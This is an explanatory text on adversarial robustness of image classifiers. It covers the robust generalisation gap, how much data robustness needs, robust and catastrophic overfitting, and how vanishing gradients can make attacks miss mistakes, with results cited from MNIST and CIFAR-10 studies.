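Checking every allowed change is rarely feasible for a deep network, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for an allowed change that causes a mistake. Most attacks follow gradients, as training does, but they adjust the image instead of the weights and try to raise the loss. Accuracy under an attack is always at least as high as robust accuracy, because the attack may miss mistakes that a better one would find.

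*Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports the following accuracies for a small convolutional network on MNIST.

| Largest change per pixel | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% |
| 0.05 | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 6.02% |
| 0.30 | 0.41% |

Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this network's accuracy gap is at most 1.4 points. It still misclassifies two thirds of the test images at a limit of 0.15.

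### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how such failures can occur without any visible overfitting. Suppose there are two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. To cause a mistake, the adversary has to push $y\,w\cdot x$ below zero. The most effective change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_j|$ for pixel $j$. The prediction is therefore right under every allowed change exactly when

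$$y\,w\cdot x > \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The sum has as many terms as the image has pixels, so tiny changes can have a large total effect.

For example, let each image have 10,000 pixels. The class contributes +1 or −1 to each pixel, with opposite signs for the two classes, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5 comes on top. The learner multiplies each training image by its label and uses the average as its weights. The adversary may change each pixel by 0.5, a tenth of the noise. Approximate results are:

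| Training images | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 100% | Below 0.01% | 100 points |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 100% | 29% | 71 points |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

After training on one image, each weight is the class signal of ±1 plus noise about five times as large. On a new image, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the pixels, so their products mostly cancel. The score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so a mistake requires a score almost four standard deviations below average. An adversary who changes each pixel by 0.5 can use the sign of its weight to make every change lower the score, so the score falls by about 20,000. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the score by only about 250. The classifier therefore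 very rarely misclassifies a random image, but almost every image is close to one that it misclassifies.

A classifier with weights of exactly ±1 is robust on this problem, because the adversary can lower its score by only 5,000, and the score stays ten standard deviations above zero. Averaging more images brings the learned weights close to these values, but ordinary test accuracy doesn't show that more images are needed. Good predictors in Ranade and Sahai's regression model are also sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

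Nonlinear neural networks also have misclassified inputs in many directions around their test images. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports more than 50 separate adversarial directions for every CIFAR-10 test image in its experiments. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 for over 95% of the images, and the misclassified inputs were much further from the test images.

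### How much data robustness takes

The need for extra data in the linear example does not come from a poor learning method. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that it applies to every method. In their version, the class signal in each of $d$ pixels is itself a random number with variance 1, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The argument runs as follows:

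1. After $n$ training examples, the best estimate of the signal has entries with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$.
2. For anyone who knows only these examples, new images of one class centre on the estimate, and new images of the other class centre on its negative.
3. If every entry of the estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract the estimate from images of the first class and add it to images of the second. The learner can then no longer tell the classes apart, and no classifier beats guessing.

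The largest of $d$ normally distributed entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations from the mean. If $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the adversary can defeat the classifier until the number of training examples $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. Simple averaging withstands the adversary with a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, so the bound is nearly exact. One example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, regardless of the number of pixels.

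Schmidt and colleagues then measured the robust gap in convolutional networks. They used adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and updates the weights on the altered versions:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, with a small robust gap. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet classified its whole training set correctly even under attack but reached only 47% robust test accuracy, a robust gap of about 50 points. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so its ordinary gap was at most about 13 points. There was more direct evidence about sample size from a set of house-number photographs with over 600,000 training images, where ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

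MNIST is easier partly because its pixels are nearly all black or white. An adversary who can change a pixel by only 0.1 cannot turn black into white, so rounding each pixel removes the perturbation. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed layer that does roughly this, and their MNIST networks became robust with far fewer training images. The same layer made no significant difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10. A small robust gap on MNIST is therefore poor evidence that the gap will be small on photographs.

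### Why the robust gap can also be small

Like the ordinary gap, the robust gap can be small because the network fails on both the training and test sets. When the perturbation limit is zero, the two gaps are equal. As the limit grows, an ordinarily trained network eventually fails on almost all training and test images, so its robust gap shrinks towards zero. The MNIST network with 0.41% accuracy at a limit of 0.30 probably has almost no robust gap at that limit.

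Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds how much an adversary adds to the complexity of the learning problem. Rademacher complexity, written $\mathfrak{R}$, measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise, and a low value guarantees a small loss gap. Let $\mathcal L$ be the ordinary losses for all permitted weights $\theta$, and $\tilde{\mathcal L}_\varepsilon$ the losses under the worst allowed change. Then

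$$\big|\mathfrak{R}(\tilde{\mathcal L}_\varepsilon)-\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal L)\big| \le \sup_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Delta_\theta(z_i,\varepsilon),$$

where $\Delta_\theta(z_i,\varepsilon)$ is the most that an allowed change can raise the loss on training example $i$. If no permitted weights let the adversary raise the training loss much, the guarantee for the robust loss gap is almost as good as for the ordinary one. Chu's experiments support the prediction that the added complexity does not blow up in deeper or wider networks. But a bound on the gap does not limit the error when the robust training loss is itself high.

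Noisy labels lead to a bound in the other direction. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study predictors with square loss whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance an input moves. If the adversary can move inputs by a distance $\rho$ and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\text{robust loss gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\text{training loss}}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

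Suppose the labels are ±1 and a random 10% are wrong, regardless of the input, so the noise variance is 0.36. A predictor that fits every training label exactly, with $L\rho=0.3$, has a robust loss gap of at least 0.27. A steeper predictor is no better, but at $L\rho=0.6$ the guaranteed gap falls to zero, because the adversary can do so much damage on the training examples that the bound no longer separates their loss from the loss on new examples.

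### Features that generalise but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that adversaries exploit are accidents of training. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the image as that class. Almost every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set still classified about 63% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

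The only consistent link between these images and their labels was the perturbation, so the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the class of new images. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a small change can reverse them. Relying on them raises a network's test accuracy and narrows the gap between its training and test accuracy on unperturbed images, but it also makes the network easier to fool. This vulnerability is not overfitting, since the patterns carry over to unseen images.

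In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found one form of robustness that goes together with good test accuracy. They distinguish changes that keep an image on the data manifold, the set of realistic images, from changes that leave it. Making a handwritten 7 more slanted keeps it on the manifold, while adding a faint pattern of dots takes it off. They used simple convolutional networks and several datasets, including Fashion-MNIST and artificial images of letters. They knew the manifold exactly for the artificial images and approximated it with an image generator for real ones.

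As the networks got more training data, their test error and their vulnerability to changes along the manifold both fell. Their vulnerability to ordinary adversarial perturbations, which mostly leave the manifold, was largely unrelated to test error. This makes sense because a test set contains other realistic images and hardly any with faint patterns of dots. For a given training accuracy, a smaller gap may therefore indicate more robustness to realistic variation, but it gives little information about robustness to the perturbations that most attacks find.

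### A smaller gap with less robustness

*P-CapsNets, a General Form of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports a counterexample on MNIST. Its network passes blocks of numbers between layers, where a convolutional network passes single numbers. At the end of training, the network had a smaller loss gap than a convolutional baseline, and Chen and colleagues conjectured that it generalises better. They then tested both networks on 1,000 adversarial images made to fool a third network.

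| Largest change per pixel | Convolutional baseline | P-CapsNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.09% | 98.66% |
| 0.10 | 98.01% | 94.40% |
| 0.15 | 95.52% | 81.35% |
| 0.20 | 89.84% | 59.52% |
| 0.30 | 54.51% | 25.11% |

The network with the smaller loss gap was less robust at every limit, and also when the attack used the network itself, so anyone choosing between the two by loss gap would have picked the more vulnerable one. The experiment does not show that a smaller gap causes vulnerability, though. Chen and colleagues point out that their network has 3,688 parameters and the baseline 35.4 million, which could explain the difference in robustness. The loss gaps also may not be on the same scale, because P-CapsNets use a margin loss and the baseline originally used cross-entropy.

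### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, fitting every label seems to do little harm to test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, robust test accuracy peaks partway through and then declines, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. It is overfitting in the strict sense, because the same network did better at an earlier epoch. They found that stopping early matched most of the gains reported for newer versions of adversarial training.

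*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, speeds up the early stages of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but does not by itself prevent the late decline. The paper recommends choosing the epoch by robust validation accuracy rather than by accuracy on unaltered images.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the decline to particular training images. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, ten random seeds for each of six robust training methods. They looked for images that all 60 networks got wrong under attack, even at the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Among the 50,000 training images, there were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Smaller networks seem unable to represent the features needed to recognise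 these images robustly. Mislabelling alone would not explain why the number falls as networks grow.

In Lee and Chung's theoretical model, a network that cannot detect the useful feature in an image can fit the image's label only by memorising noise. The memorised noise eventually overwhelms the robust features learned from other images. The targets in the loss function determine how strongly training encourages this memorisation. In a two-class task, the network predicts a probability near 0.5 for an image it cannot learn. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit then has a magnitude of about 0.49 if the target is 0.99, but about zero if the target is 0.5.

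In some training methods, a second network, the teacher, supplies the targets for the student network. Lee and Chung found that a highly robust teacher could make robust overfitting worse if it was confident about images that the student could not learn. Teachers that were uncertain about those images produced more robust students. Label smoothing also lowers the target for the correct class, but by the same amount for every image, so it would not make a larger correction for the images that cause the problem.

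#### A failure that the training attack misses

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each attack requires several gradient steps, so some researchers train with a one-step attack instead. This can cause a much more sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. In an experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robust validation accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, and the collapse itself took only 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images kept rising, and the network still resisted the one-step attack. Only a stronger, ten-step attack revealed the failure. A copy of the network that used a running average of its weights stayed robust throughout.

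Measuring the robust gap with the one-step attack would not have revealed this at all, so reports of a robust gap need to name the attack as well as the size limit.

### Whether a better loss also brings robustness

Square loss has a natural stopping point and keeps a network's outputs bounded, so one might expect it to make the network harder to fool. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, compared it with cross-entropy in residual networks on CIFAR-10, averaging five runs. Their version of square loss uses equally spaced target vectors for the classes. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255 under a gradient attack and under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, some of which don't use the network's gradients.

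| Network | Loss | Ordinary test accuracy | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15% | 8.81% | 2.74% |
| ResNet-18 | Square loss | 95.04% | 30.53% | 4.10% |
| Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.94% | 1.04% | 0.33% |
| Wide ResNet | Square loss | 95.02% | 37.47% | 5.37% |

Under the gradient attack, square loss seems to make the Wide ResNet 36 points more robust. Under AutoAttack the advantage shrinks to 5 points, and at a perturbation limit of 8/255 accuracy is zero with both losses. The ordinary gap between training and test accuracy would not have predicted even the apparent advantage. If both ResNet-18 networks fitted all their training labels, their gaps are 4.9 points with cross-entropy and 5.0 with square loss.

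Hu and colleagues also combined each loss with adversarial training. Square loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 37.1% to 40.5% in one setting and from 41.9% to 44.8% in another, without lowering ordinary accuracy. These gains are more convincing because AutoAttack is a strong attack. But the networks with square loss were also trained against a different kind of attack, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

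Theory also supports a limited benefit. For very wide networks and classes that don't overlap, Hu and colleagues prove that square loss keeps the decision boundary at least a fixed distance $C$ from the data. The theorem does not give the size of $C$. The distance is also Euclidean, so an adversary who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move it a distance of $C$ by changing each value by only about $C/55$.

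#### How a loss can hide mistakes from an attack

An attack that tries to raise the square loss may succeed without changing the prediction. Suppose a network is shown a picture of a cat and matches its targets exactly, with an output of 1 for cat and 0 for every other class. Raising the cat output to 3 increases the square loss from 0 to 4, but the prediction is still "cat". Hu and colleagues therefore tried an attack based on the direction of the output vector instead of its length. It rarely beat the usual attack with cross-entropy, which they used for the gradient-attack results above.

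Cross-entropy can cause a different problem, because training keeps enlarging the logits and computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, $1+e^{-20}$ rounds to exactly 1. For an image with a margin of 20 between the logits of two classes, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit. With margins above about 100, the gradients with respect to the other logits vanish too. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, even if a misclassified image lies very close to the original.

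van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, show that this has misled researchers. A 2024 study had reported that networks become robust if training continues long after they have fitted their training data. Van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced the effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for a million steps. Accuracy under a gradient attack rose suddenly late in training. They then shrank the logits before computing the attack's gradients, which changes no prediction, and the attack left practically no accuracy. The mistakes had been there all along. Calculating with 64-bit numbers only delayed the false robustness, because the logits kept growing.

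With square loss, the apparent robustness had a different cause. The optimiser Adam can take steps that are much too large when gradients become tiny. This made training unstable and left many units in the MNIST networks permanently inactive. A more stable version of Adam removed the apparent robustness on MNIST. Some of the fully connected MNIST networks with unstable training kept a little robustness under stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that the instability may have helped slightly, or that even stronger attacks would succeed.

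These results are a reason for caution about any training objective that weakens gradients. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary training of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for correct answers. Both networks had about 75% accuracy under the weakest attack. As the attack's size limit grew, accuracy fell to 5% with ordinary training but only to 56% with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the difference to small, unstable gradients that are hard for an attack to follow. Such gradients explain why a gradient-based attack fails, but the network may still misclassify images close to the originals, and another kind of attack could find them.

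A simple check can expose some false claims of robustness. If an adversary can change each pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier must then give every image the same answer. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so true robust accuracy at that limit is at most 10%. If measured accuracy under an attack is higher, the attack has missed some of the classifier's mistakes.
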